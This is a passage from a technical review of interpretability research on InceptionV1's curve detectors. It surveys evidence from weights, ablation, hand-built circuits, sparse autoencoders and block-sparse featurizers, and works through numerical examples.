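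Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, compared people with newer systems by having each choose between two names for an object. All five vision networks were almost perfect on upright objects, but the best scored only 70.1% on rotated ones, where guessing would give 50%. People with unlimited time scored 98.9%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that handles both images and text, scored 97.7%. Other such models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

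Another network had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated images, which made the test harder for networks. On the rest, the best network reached only 82% accuracy, while people were nearly perfect. When people saw each image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell towards that of the networks, so people seem to need extra processing time to recognize objects reliably in unusual poses.

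More recent comparisons show large differences between networks. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), three DINO networks, which learn without labels, and CLIP handled changes of viewpoint best. SigLIP2, which learns from images paired with text, became much worse at extreme viewpoints. Yet it was among the best networks at Doshi and colleagues' picture puzzles, so a network can be very sensitive to how parts are arranged and still do badly at extreme viewpoints.

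Other studies compare pose information across a network's layers. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tests whether a network's responses can be used to distinguish a rotated object from a mirrored copy. Intermediate layers did better than final ones, and larger rotations were harder. *PoseBench* (2026) also finds that information about an object's rotation is strongest in an intermediate layer under controlled conditions, but in a deeper layer when the object's appearance varies.

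We would expect this if networks first represented different views separately and later merged them, as the dog-head circuit seems to do. However, both studies measure whole layers, and a layer can contain information about pose without having a separate unit for each view. The results therefore don't show that newer networks use the same design.

Instead of merging views, a network can handle pose by undoing the rotation before it classifies the image. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (Dinh and Deny, 2026) describes a network that learns an operation for doing this. Dinh and Deny trained it on digits rotated by up to 72 degrees in either direction, and its accuracy stayed nearly constant at all rotation angles. The accuracy of a similar network without the operation fell sharply outside the training range. But these were simple digits rotated in the image plane,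 for which a single linear layer was enough to prepare the image. Dinh and Deny did not know how many layers rotation in depth would require.

Rendering a dog's head at many angles, as Olah and colleagues suggested, would show how far the invariance of InceptionV1's unit extends. Let φ be the angle by which the head turns away from the camera, with negative values for left and positive values for right. If the unit only combines a left-facing and a right-facing case, its response should be roughly

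a(φ) ≈ h(φ − θ) + h(φ + θ),

where h is the tuning curve of each pathway and θ is the angle that excites it most. For a narrow h, the response would have two peaks and a dip for heads that face the camera. Inhibition between the pathways would deepen the dip, because a frontal view gives some evidence for both directions. A level response would suggest that the unit also receives evidence from frontal views, perhaps through the more direct routes. One would then have to tilt the head up and down as well, since a unit could respond to every angle in a horizontal circle and still miss a dog seen from above.

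## Evidence from weights, ablation and hand-built copies

Most of the evidence about the curve detectors comes from choosing or changing images and recording how the units respond. Olah and colleagues' last three arguments in *Zoom In* are based instead on the weights leading into the curve detectors, the weights leading out of them, and a copy of the circuit with weights set by hand. Researchers can also switch units off and measure what changes. These methods are most useful for testing the claims that the units have no rare second function and that later layers use their responses, since both are hard to test with images alone.

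### How the weights build a curve detector

A curve detector in 3b gets its input mainly from line units and less selective curve detectors in the layer below, mixed3a. For each of these lower units, it has a grid of 25 weights, one for each nearby position. Olah and colleagues found that the grids for early curve detectors with the same orientation as the 3b unit had strong positive weights along an arc in that orientation and zero or slightly negative weights around it. The grids for early detectors with the opposite orientation had negative weights along the arc.

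A simplified example shows what this arrangement does. Suppose that a unit detects arcs that bulge upwards. Its weights for the early detector with the same orientation might be:

| | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second row | −1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Middle row | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Fourth row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
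| Bottom row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the early detector of arcs that bulge downwards, let the weights be −2 wherever this table has a 4, and 0 elsewhere. Let the bias be −10. Each early detector responds with 10 at every position along an arc that suits it and with 3 along a straight line. It also responds with 2 along an arc that faces the wrong way, which is the "echo" found in the lower layers. The results are:

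| Contents of the patch | Input from "upward" detector | Input from "downward" detector | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward arc along the five 4s | 200 | −20 | 170 |
| The same arc one row lower | −30 | 0 | −40 |
| Straight line along the second row | 30 | −18 | 2 |
| Downward arc through the three central 4s, with its ends in the top row | 20 | −60 | −50 |

The network still detects the arc in the second line of results, because it applies the same filter one row lower, where the arc fits. The straight line barely excites the unit. Without the negative weights, the downward arc would have produced 20 − 10 = 10, so the 3b unit would have had the echo too. Inhibition from opposing curves may therefore explain why the curve detectors in 3b have no echoes, although the units that feed into them do.

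A real curve with a radius of 60 pixels bends much less than the one in the example. Between the centre of the grid and its edge, 16 pixels away, it drops by only about 2 pixels, a quarter of the gap between neighbouring positions. The layout of the weights can do little to distinguish such a gentle arc from a straight line. That distinction presumably depends largely on the units in mixed3a, which already respond differently to curves and straight lines.

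The weights also vary with orientation as expected. An early detector at a slightly different angle from the 3b unit has stronger positive weights on the side of the arc that it matches better. The whole pattern rotates from one 3b detector to the next. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues illustrated this rotation with four detectors 90 degrees apart, which they chose for their even spacing and clean weights. The pattern may be less tidy in the other six.

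Other connections may explain the detectors' milder preferences. Line units in the early layers receive positive weights from units that respond when the colour changes across the line, and negative weights from units that respond when it changes along the line. A curve detector built from these line units should respond more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. *Curve Detectors*, the OpenAI team's article on the ten units, also describes "combed edge" units two layers below 3b. These respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it, and the network uses them to build later curve detectors. The preference for combing can therefore be traced to earlier units in the circuit, although this doesn't show whether it is useful or a side effect.

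### What the weights leave unexplained

A random sample of photographs can miss a rare second function in a neuron, but any second function needs weights to produce it. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights that suggested another cause of strong responses. They also said they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

These small weights are hard to dismiss because there are so many of them. Szegedy and colleagues list 256 units in mixed3a, so each curve detector has 256 × 25 = 6,400 weights. Suppose that 6,000 of them are small and each contributes about 1 to the pre-activation, with a random sign. Their total would typically be about 77 in either direction (the square root of 6,000). But if some texture made a tenth of them contribute with the same sign, they would add 600. Small weights can therefore together give a unit a second function that can't be seen in any single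 weight.

The published weights are also approximate because they leave out the ReLU on the compressed channels. Suppose one such channel has a weight of 1 from unit A and −1 from unit B, and the curve detector has a weight of 4 from the channel. The multiplied-out weights are then 4 for A and −4 for B. If A's activation is 10 and B's is 30, these weights give a contribution of 40 − 120 = −80. In the real network, the ReLU changes the channel's total of 10 − 30 = −20 to 0, so the channel contributes nothing. A large negative weight like B's may therefore only cancel some excitation, even though it looks like strong inhibition.

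For opposing curves, though, the responses of 3b:379 to photographs show the same inhibition. Those responses came from the full network with the ReLU in place, so we don't have to rely on the multiplied-out weights.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, developed a way to measure how much a simplified circuit leaves out. They started from a problem with diagrams like those in *Zoom In*, which show a few connections and omit the rest without showing that the unit would still respond in the same way. Their method deletes most of the grids of weights that lead to a unit, without any retraining, and checks whether its responses survive. To decide which grids to keep, they gave each one the score

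(1/N) Σ |a × ∂f/∂a|,

where a is the grid's output at one of N positions and ∂f/∂a is how fast the target unit's response f changes with that output. They then correlated the unit's responses before and after the deletions on 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

The researchers tested 60 randomly chosen units in each of several networks, including InceptionV1. Choosing which grids to keep by gradient-based scores preserved the units' responses better than keeping those with the largest weights. Reading a circuit from its largest weights can therefore mislead, since a large weight matters little if the unit behind it is rarely active. For one AlexNet unit, 13 of 12,864 grids were enough to produce responses that correlated closely with the originals. This small circuit responded mainly to a magenta dot, although the unit's synthesised image had suggested something far more complex. The paper gives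 no separate result for curve detectors.

Hamblin and colleagues also used the method on a unit that responded to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders, in a version of AlexNet trained to rely on fewer weights. They extracted one circuit that preserved the unit's responses to the terriers and another that preserved its responses to the cylinders. As they deleted more weights, each circuit lost its response to the other category first. The two circuits used mostly the same first-layer units but differed in later layers. When the researchers divided the images at random instead of by category, the two circuits were nearly the same.

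Comparing two extracted circuits would be a useful test of purity for 3b:379. One circuit would come from patches with clear curves, and the other from the "unrelated" patches that also excite the unit. If the second set contains faint arcs, as the OpenAI team believed, the same weights should explain the responses to both sets. Two separable circuits would suggest that the unit has a second function.

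### What later layers do with the response

The argument from use is based on the layer after 3b, where the curve detectors feed units for circles, spirals and surfaces curved in three dimensions. Olah and colleagues reported that these units use the curve detectors as expected.

Geometry determines where a circle unit's positive weights should be. On a circle of radius r around the unit's centre, the arc that bulges in direction θ lies at the point (r cos θ, r sin θ). The detector of upward arcs should therefore have its positive weights above the centre, the detector of rightward arcs to the right, and so on around the circle. According to Olah and colleagues, the network uses the same general pattern at different scales, combining small curves into a small circle unit in mixed3a and the larger curves of mixed3b into a large circle unit in mixed4a.

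This arrangement makes sense if each response stands for an arc at a particular angle, which supports the claim that layer 4a uses the detectors' responses as information about curves. If layer 4a used the curve detectors only to recognise fur, there would be no reason for their weights to follow the outline of a circle.

The arrangement is weaker evidence that the units detect curves and not straight edges. Short edges placed end to end can also form a rough circle, and InceptionV1 builds a small circle unit from line-like units. A circle unit could therefore also take input from detectors of oriented edges. The test with drawn arcs that became gradually flatter is better evidence on this point.

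Labeling units by their connections also risks circular reasoning. We might call a unit in 3b a curve detector because a circle unit draws on it, and call the later unit a circle detector because it draws on curve detectors. Both labels could then be wrong but consistent with each other. To avoid this, at least one unit's label has to rest on independent evidence, such as its responses to drawings. Choosing which later units to show creates a similar problem, because every unit in 3b connects to many units in 4a. A more convincing test would rank all the units in 4a by how strongly 3b:379 affects them, and have people label the top ones without knowing where the list came from. Repeating this for other units in 3b would show how often curved shapes come up anyway.

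Hamblin and colleagues provide evidence from AlexNet that depends less on labels. They studied a unit that seemed to detect concentric circles, and showed it drawings of quarter-circle arcs of various sizes and angles. They then extracted the circuit behind its response to one arc. The circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that angle, but not to arcs at other angles. A circuit for an arc at a second angle behaved the same way, and the two circuits shared less than 10% of their weight grids. Right-angled corners inhibited the unit, also through separate circuits for different angles. At least one circle unit therefore combines separately computed arcs and distinguishes them from corners. However, this unit is in a different network, and the study did not identify curve detectors among its inputs.

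### A copy with weights set by hand

If researchers understand how a circuit works, they should be able to build another one. The OpenAI team did this for the curve detectors, in what Olah called a "clean room" reimplementation, a software engineering term for rewriting a program without copying its code. A small Python program set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending with curve detectors.

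The copy follows the same steps as the original. Edge filters feed rough line units, which feed better line units and early curve detectors, which feed the final curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights lie along the shape that the next unit should detect. The circuit reportedly involves around 50,000 parameters, but the families of rotated units make it much simpler, because one pattern of weights can be rotated to serve every orientation.

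*Curve Circuits* compares the copy with the original on drawn curves and reports that the artificial units approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The copy reproduces this geometric part of curve detection, but reportedly lacks the robustness to colour and texture that lets the original units work on such varied photographs. Some of the small, unexplained weights may provide that robustness, in which case they help detect curves and are not signs of a second function.

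A working copy proves that the algorithm is sufficient to produce these responses. It doesn't prove that InceptionV1 uses the algorithm, because different algorithms can produce the same responses, just as two programs can sort a list by different methods. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this one comes from its weights, where the researchers found it. The copy tests their interpretation of those weights, because a verbal account of a circuit can omit a necessary step without anyone noticing, but a network built from an incomplete account will probably fail.

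If the hand-built copy made the same mistakes as the real units, that would be stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than if both responded to clear arcs, as any good curve detector should. For example, there is no obvious reason for two different algorithms to have the same wisps, the fine streaks where a tiny change in a drawing sharply alters the response. One could also replace the real units in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones. If the circle units and the final classifications hardly changed, the copy would have captured what the rest of the network uses. It might well fail this test on photographs, given its reported weakness with colour and texture.

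### The dispute over selective units

In an ablation, researchers disable a unit, usually by setting its activation to zero for every image, and measure how the network's behaviour changes. This is a more direct test of whether the network uses the unit than reading the unit's outgoing weights, because a connection may exist without affecting the network's behaviour.

Early results seemed to threaten the whole project of studying individual units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one category are especially important. For each unit, they calculated

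selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the category that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all other categories. The result is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every category and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing it (0.095). In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, the correlation was negative (−0.428), so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. They concluded that networks may not need individually selective units to perform well.

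Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed individual units from a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it reduced accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy for waterfalls by 50%. A drop of 50 percentage points in one of 365 categories lowers the average across categories by only 0.14 points.

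Picking the worst-affected category exaggerates the damage somewhat, because among so many categories, one will always lose a few images by chance. Each category had 200 test images. If a removal randomly turned 2% of the classifications from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, the worst of the 365 categories would typically lose about 4 percentage points. The drops for hostels and waterfalls are far too large to be due to chance.

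Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's overall importance, but found that it predicted the damage to the worst-affected category much better. However, a review from the same year, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), described the relationship as significant but fairly weak, with a correlation of magnitude about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a category, but many were unimportant. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found similar variety, with some units mattering for most categories, some for a few, and some for none.

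The dispute has limited relevance to curve detectors, because it concerns selectivity for categories, and objects in many categories have curved outlines. A unit that responded only to curves could have an average activation of 12 for clocks and 8 for everything else, which would give it a category selectivity of only (12 − 8) ÷ (12 + 8) = 0.2. Morcos and colleagues said that their results might extend to selectivity for features, but that they had not examined this.

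A result on orientation is more relevant to curve detectors. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study by Ukita, who found that removing units with strong orientation preferences harmed accuracy more than removing units with weak ones. This suggests that classifiers use orientation, but it is not evidence that they use curves.

### Why removing a unit can mislead

The same paper argues that redundancy can make single-unit ablations misleading. Suppose a network gives the correct category for a photograph a score of 200, with ten curve detectors contributing 20 each, and gives the closest rival a score of 120. Removing any one detector lowers the correct category's score to 180, so the network's answer doesn't change. Removing five lowers it to 100, and the network gets the answer wrong. Ablating the detectors one at a time would therefore make each look unimportant, even though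 the network depends on the group.

Zhou and colleagues found an effect of this kind when they removed several units from one layer, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given category. Accuracy on that category fell by an average of about 28% after five removals and more than 40% after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. Redundancy is a particular concern for the curve detectors because neighbouring units respond to overlapping ranges of orientation.

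The rest of the network can also compensate for a missing unit. Units that the missing one inhibited may respond more, as in the dog-head circuit, even though the network's weights stay fixed and it can't learn a replacement. The measured change then combines the loss of one signal with increases in others.

An ablation can also put the network in a state that no photograph would produce. Zero is a normal value for 3b:379, which is inactive on 89% of patches, but it isn't normal for all ten curve detectors to be inactive while the line units around them respond to the rim of a bowl. Later units may then behave strangely because the combination is unusual, rather than because they depend on information about the curve.

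Morcos and colleagues found that replacing the activation with its average did more damage than setting it to zero. For a curve detector, a constant average would amount to a faint curve at all 784 positions in the image. Substituting the unit's responses to another photograph keeps each value realistic but still indicates curves where the image has none.

Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn a certain kind of unit in the first place. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes a test of this in which networks are trained with a penalty on selectivity for categories. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite the results as evidence that networks do not need such selectivity, and that it sometimes impairs them. They suggest that studying selective units may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function. But a network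 that could have learned to do without a kind of unit may still rely on it once training has produced it, and claims about InceptionV1 concern how that particular network works.

### Removing the curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* mentions editing circuits to ablate units as one of the techniques that came out of the OpenAI project, but it reports no measurement of how removing the curve detectors affects circle units, spiral units or the recognition of round objects. The published evidence that the network uses these detectors is therefore mainly the pattern of their outgoing weights.

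Olah and colleagues set a higher standard when they argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that such claims require a stable causal unit, predictable effects of an intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure, and that current causal interpretations often don't meet these requirements.

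A researcher could test whether the circle unit in 4a uses a curve detector as a sign of an upward arc by removing only the detector of upward arcs. If it does, the circle unit should respond less to a drawn circle, and the loss should come from the top of the circle. Erasing the top of the drawing should then reduce the response much less than it did before the removal, while erasing the bottom should reduce it about as much as before. If the removal weakened the response to every part of the circle equally, the circle unit would not be using the detector in this way. Neighbouring detectors would make up for some of the loss, so the researcher might have to remove two or three at once.

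To test the whole family, one could remove all ten units and compare how much worse the network gets at recognizing round objects, such as clocks and bowls, and objects with mostly straight outlines. Removing many other sets of ten units from 3b, matched for activity and size of outgoing weights, would show how much damage to expect from removing any ten units. The researcher should choose the categories and the size of difference that would count as success before seeing the results, since among 1,000 categories it is easy to find some round objects that the network recognizes less well.

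Removing all ten curve detectors might still leave much of the network's information about curves in place. Gorton (2024), who reported the additional detectors in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found that at least some units that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. If several of those units together carry information about an arc, a circle unit could still respond to the arc without the ten detectors. In that case, if removing the detectors did little damage, it would show only that the network can do without them, not that it doesn't use curves. Heavy damage would also be ambiguous if the ten detectors carried information about anything besides curves. To remove only the curve information, a researcher would first have to find out which combinations of units carry it.

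## Whether the thing that detects is a neuron, a direction or a subspace

The earlier tests all looked for curve detectors among single units. But a layer could also represent a curve as a pattern of activity across many units, and a researcher who studies one unit at a time would then miss some detectors and misread others. Since 2024, researchers have returned to InceptionV1 with methods that search for such patterns.

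### Superposition

At each position in an image, each of the 480 units in 3b produces one activation. Together, these activations define a point in a 480-dimensional space with one axis for each unit. A direction in this space is a mixture of units in fixed proportions. The simplest directions lie along a single axis and correspond to individual units.

The space can hold only 480 exactly perpendicular directions, but many more nearly perpendicular ones. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to represent more features than they have units. The features then interfere with one another slightly, but this does little harm as long as few are present at once.

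Superposition would explain why some units, such as 4e:55, respond to unrelated things. Suppose a layer has two units and three features. Feature A excites only the first unit, B excites only the second, and C excites both equally. Each unit then responds to two features, although each feature has its own direction. If both activations are 5, the patch might contain C alone, or A and B together. If each feature appears independently in 1% of patches, C is present 100 times as often as A and B together, so C is the better guess.

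### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to make guesses of this kind. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first:

1. Take the list of activations x at one position in an image.
2. For each feature i in a large set, calculate its strength fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ), where eᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ is a constant.
3. Rebuild the activations as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a fixed offset.
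4. Adjust the weights, constants and directions to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, and repeat with more activations.

The first term in step 4 is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for every active feature, weighted by λ. In the two-unit example, explaining the activations by A and B gives a penalty of 5 + 5 = 10 before multiplying by λ. Explaining them by C, which lies along the diagonal, gives only √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1.

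For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the network's first five layers, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet picture. The SAE for layer 3b covered only the 96 units of the 5×5 branch, where the curve detectors are, and had 768 features, eight for each unit. When Gorton tested the features on drawn curves, some closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled gaps between them.

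Mixing units should produce some of these extra features. If two neighbouring curve detectors have equal bell-shaped responses, their sum has a single peak halfway between them only when their peaks are no more than two standard deviations apart. In the wider gaps, neighbouring curve detectors alone would produce two peaks, so other units probably carry some of the information.

Some units respond to curves in two directions. One of them, 3b:359, contributed mainly to three sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a larger sparsity penalty, λ. As λ rose, the strongest response of the double feature fell, while the strongest responses of the two single-curve features grew. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the list of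 features depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

The SAE also appears to split unit 3b:376, which responds to object boundaries and prefers fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Gorton presented these splits as examples, and did not measure how many features were interpretable or how many units split cleanly.

Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one branch of a layer. Later SAEs trained on all of 3b suggested that many features spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch.

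Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found the same mixture of concentration and spread in the next five modules. Bozoukov's autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing active features. Many features in the 5×5 branches of 4b and 4c concerned animals in a particular position or facing a particular way. In one circuit, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in 4b both fed a feature for animal faces in 4c. This resembles the union in the dog-head circuit, but it is only one example, and about 60% of the 4c feature lay outside the 5×5 branch.

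### Building rotation into the search

An ordinary SAE doesn't record that two of its features are rotated copies of each other. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, built this relationship into the training. Gorton made 32 versions of each photograph, consisting of 16 rotations spaced 22.5 degrees apart and 16 flipped copies. The group crosscoder receives the activations of 3b for the original photograph only, and is trained to predict the activations at the matching point in all 32 versions.

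Each feature therefore has 32 lists of predicted activations, and comparing them shows its symmetry. A line feature's list after a half-turn resembled its original list, while the lists for curve features matched again only after a full turn. This agrees with the rotation tests on single units, and it comes from photographs that nobody had selected for containing curves. The plots also compare flipped versions with rotated ones, which is close to the flip test for an arc, but Gorton discusses only the rotations.

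The crosscoder's features fell into groups that largely matched the families the OpenAI team had described by eye. This matters because Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, had called those families "ad-hoc" and left open whether they reflect real clusters. Gorton reported that the groups were clearer than those from an ordinary SAE, but the comparison was uneven. Gorton measured the distance between crosscoder features after the best available rotation or flip, which puts rotated copies close together by definition, but measured the distance between SAE features without any rotation.

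### Treating a feature as a small subspace

If an arc rotates smoothly through 360 degrees, the activations it produces should trace a smooth closed loop in activation space. Gorton mentioned earlier evidence that the curve features form a manifold, a smooth shape of this kind.

An SAE tends to split such a loop into many features, each covering a narrow range of angles, because it is trained to keep few features active at once. Specifying a point on a circle takes two numbers, which would require two active features, but a feature reserved for arcs near 70 degrees can describe that part of the loop alone.

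Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that this multiplicity comes from the SAE and not from InceptionV1. Most of them work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and they include Nick Cammarata, who had labelled the patches for 3b:379. They propose block-sparse featurizers, in which one feature is a block of several directions. The version they used for curves works like this:

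1. Give each block b directions of equal length, all perpendicular to one another. Together, they span a subspace with b dimensions.
2. For each block, calculate how far the activations x extend along each of its directions. This gives b numbers, z, which can be negative.
3. Keep the few blocks for which the length ‖z‖ is greatest, and set all the others to zero.
4. Rebuild x by adding up the contributions of the remaining blocks.
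5. Adjust the directions to reduce the error, and repeat.

The penalty now depends on the number of active blocks, so an active block can use all its dimensions without increasing it. The length ‖z‖ of a block's activation indicates how strongly a feature is present, and the activation's position within the subspace indicates which version of the feature is present. For a curve, the position could give the orientation.

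To check the method, Fel and colleagues built artificial activations by adding together points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. A block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, on average, while an SAE recovered about 53%. The test shows that the method works when activations are sums of such shapes, but not that InceptionV1's activations have this structure. In another test on artificial shapes, Goodfire found that no single SAE feature covers a curved manifold but that a group of them can be used to reconstruct it. An SAE may therefore still capture the loop, but researchers would have to work out which of its features belong together.

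On InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues allowed each block 16 dimensions and then varied the orientation of drawn curves. One block stayed active at every orientation, including those between the preferred orientations of the ten curve detectors. They concluded that the detectors all "read off" a single curve manifold.

### How one loop produces many tuning curves

Let m(t) be the block's contribution to the activations when the drawn arc has orientation t. Because m(t) repeats every 360 degrees, we can write it as a sum of harmonics,

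m(t) = m₀ + Σ (uₙ cos nt + vₙ sin nt),

where m₀ is the average and uₙ and vₙ are fixed lists of numbers, one for each unit in the layer. Harmonic n goes round its own plane n times while the arc turns once. A block with 16 dimensions has room for eight such planes. The first three harmonics carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

A unit in the next layer multiplies these activations by a list of weights w. If we ignore other features and consider only one position, the block's effect on its pre-activation is

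w·m(t) = constant + Σ rₙ cos n(t − tₙ),

where w determines each rₙ and tₙ. The same formula gives the block's contribution to a unit in its own layer if w is 1 for that unit and 0 for all the others. So different lists of weights applied to the same loop produce different tuning curves, and changing the angles tₙ together moves the preferred orientation.

The first harmonic has one peak per turn, the second has two peaks 180 degrees apart, and the third has three peaks 120 degrees apart. The table leaves out the constant and gives values for harmonics that all peak at the preferred orientation. The fifth column combines the three harmonics with weights of 1, 0.56 and 0.45, which are proportional to the square roots of their shares of variance. The last column shows an invented unit with a strong second harmonic.

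| Angle from preferred orientation | First harmonic | Second | Third | First + 0.56 × second + 0.45 × third | First + 1.2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 2.20 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 1.47 |
| 60° | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| 90° | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.56 | −1.20 |
| 120° | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.33 | −1.10 |
| 150° | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.59 | −0.27 |
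| 180° | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.89 | 0.20 |

After the ReLU, the fifth column is a single bump that falls to zero a little over 50 degrees from the peak. The first harmonic alone would stay positive for 90 degrees on each side, so a narrow curve detector needs the higher harmonics. Before the ReLU, the column is most negative at 180 degrees, just as curves facing the opposite way inhibit 3b:379 most.

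The last column has a small second peak at 180 degrees, like the echoes in the lower layers. The harmonics also help explain how 3b removes these echoes. Let f(t) be the tuning curve of an early curve detector, and suppose a later unit subtracts from it half the response of the detector facing the opposite way, f(t + 180°). This multiplies the first harmonic by 1.5 and the second by 0.5. The invented unit's value at 180 degrees would change from 0.20 to −1.5 + 0.6 = −0.90, and the echo would disappear.

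Fel, Kowal and Byun write in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that certain families of curve detectors repeat every 180 degrees because they read the second harmonic. But the examples Olah and colleagues gave of families that repeat every 180 degrees appear to have been edge and line detectors. Such units could get their two peaks from earlier edge units without using the curve block, so the second harmonic is a better explanation for the echoes than for these families.

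### Whether the higher harmonics are real

Harmonics can describe any response that repeats every 360 degrees, including random noise, so some variance in the second and third harmonics is not enough to show that the network represents anything with two or three peaks. In an appendix, Fel and colleagues tested this with a null baseline, an artificial input that contains higher harmonics only by chance.

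They took the network's response to the drawn curves, kept its first harmonic, and replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy. They then passed the result through the same trained block. They also passed the first harmonic through alone, to check whether the block itself created higher harmonics. The last row of the table, which is not from their paper, gives calculated values for a family of units with identical bell-shaped tuning curves that have a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

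| Percentage of variance in each harmonic | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Null: first harmonic only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Null: first harmonic and noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Calculated: identical bell-shaped units | 43 | 30 | 16 | 7 |

Because Fel and colleagues measured the response at 1,800 orientations, the variance of the noise was spread over about 900 harmonics, with little in each. The block's second and third harmonics were hundreds of times larger than the noise in any one harmonic, so they did not come from noise or from the block itself.

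However, the null baseline doesn't test the most obvious alternative, that the harmonics come from ordinary curve detectors. For a bell-shaped tuning curve with standard deviation s in radians, the variance in harmonic n is proportional to exp(−n²s²). If all the units' tuning curves have the same shape, the variance of the whole family is split among the harmonics in the same proportions, however many units there are and wherever they peak. A standard deviation of 20 degrees is a reasonable guess for the curve detectors, since the response of such a unit would fall to 8% of its maximum at 45 degrees from its peak. With that value, the formula gives percentages close to those of the network's raw response.

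The higher harmonics are real, but they may only be a consequence of narrow tuning. Fel, Kowal and Byun call them symmetries that the model has learned, which suggests that the network has a separate representation of orientation that ignores which way the curve faces. Supporting this claim would require a baseline built from the units' measured tuning curves, and evidence that later layers use the second harmonic separately from the first.

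### Ten detectors or one variable

On one reading of these results, the ten units are still curve detectors, and each samples a different part of a shared variable. On the other, the layer has one curve feature with orientation as its internal coordinate, and the count of ten detectors is an artefact of looking at individual units.

The two readings are consistent with the same activations. Ten overlapping bell-shaped responses trace a closed loop, so finding a loop isn't evidence against the units being the detectors. InceptionV1 computes the units and the featurizer then computes the block from them, so the block doesn't cause the units' values.

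The number of curve detectors, ten, looks like an accident. Gorton's SAE found curve features at other orientations, and a different λ or a larger set of features might well have produced a different number. A unit in a later layer adds up weighted activations, so it can use a direction between two units as easily as either unit. The layer therefore gives such a unit a detector for any orientation at which the loop is intact.

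But the individual units are not arbitrary directions either, because the ReLU and max pooling act on each unit separately. Applying the ReLU to ten mixtures of the ten units, instead of to the units themselves, would change what the network computes. The thresholds on individual units help produce the narrow, echo-free responses in 3b. The hand-built copy in *Curve Circuits* also works unit by unit, and nobody appears to have built one from the description of the block.

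Fel and colleagues argue for blocks in general mainly because they are compact. Naming one active block out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, while naming three active directions out of 3,000 takes about 32. When they measured total description length, including the remaining errors, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and blocks of two to four dimensions usually did best. However, these measurements come from DINOv3, a much newer vision network. They make it plausible that a block describes curves efficiently in InceptionV1, but they don't show that InceptionV1 treats the block as a single unit.

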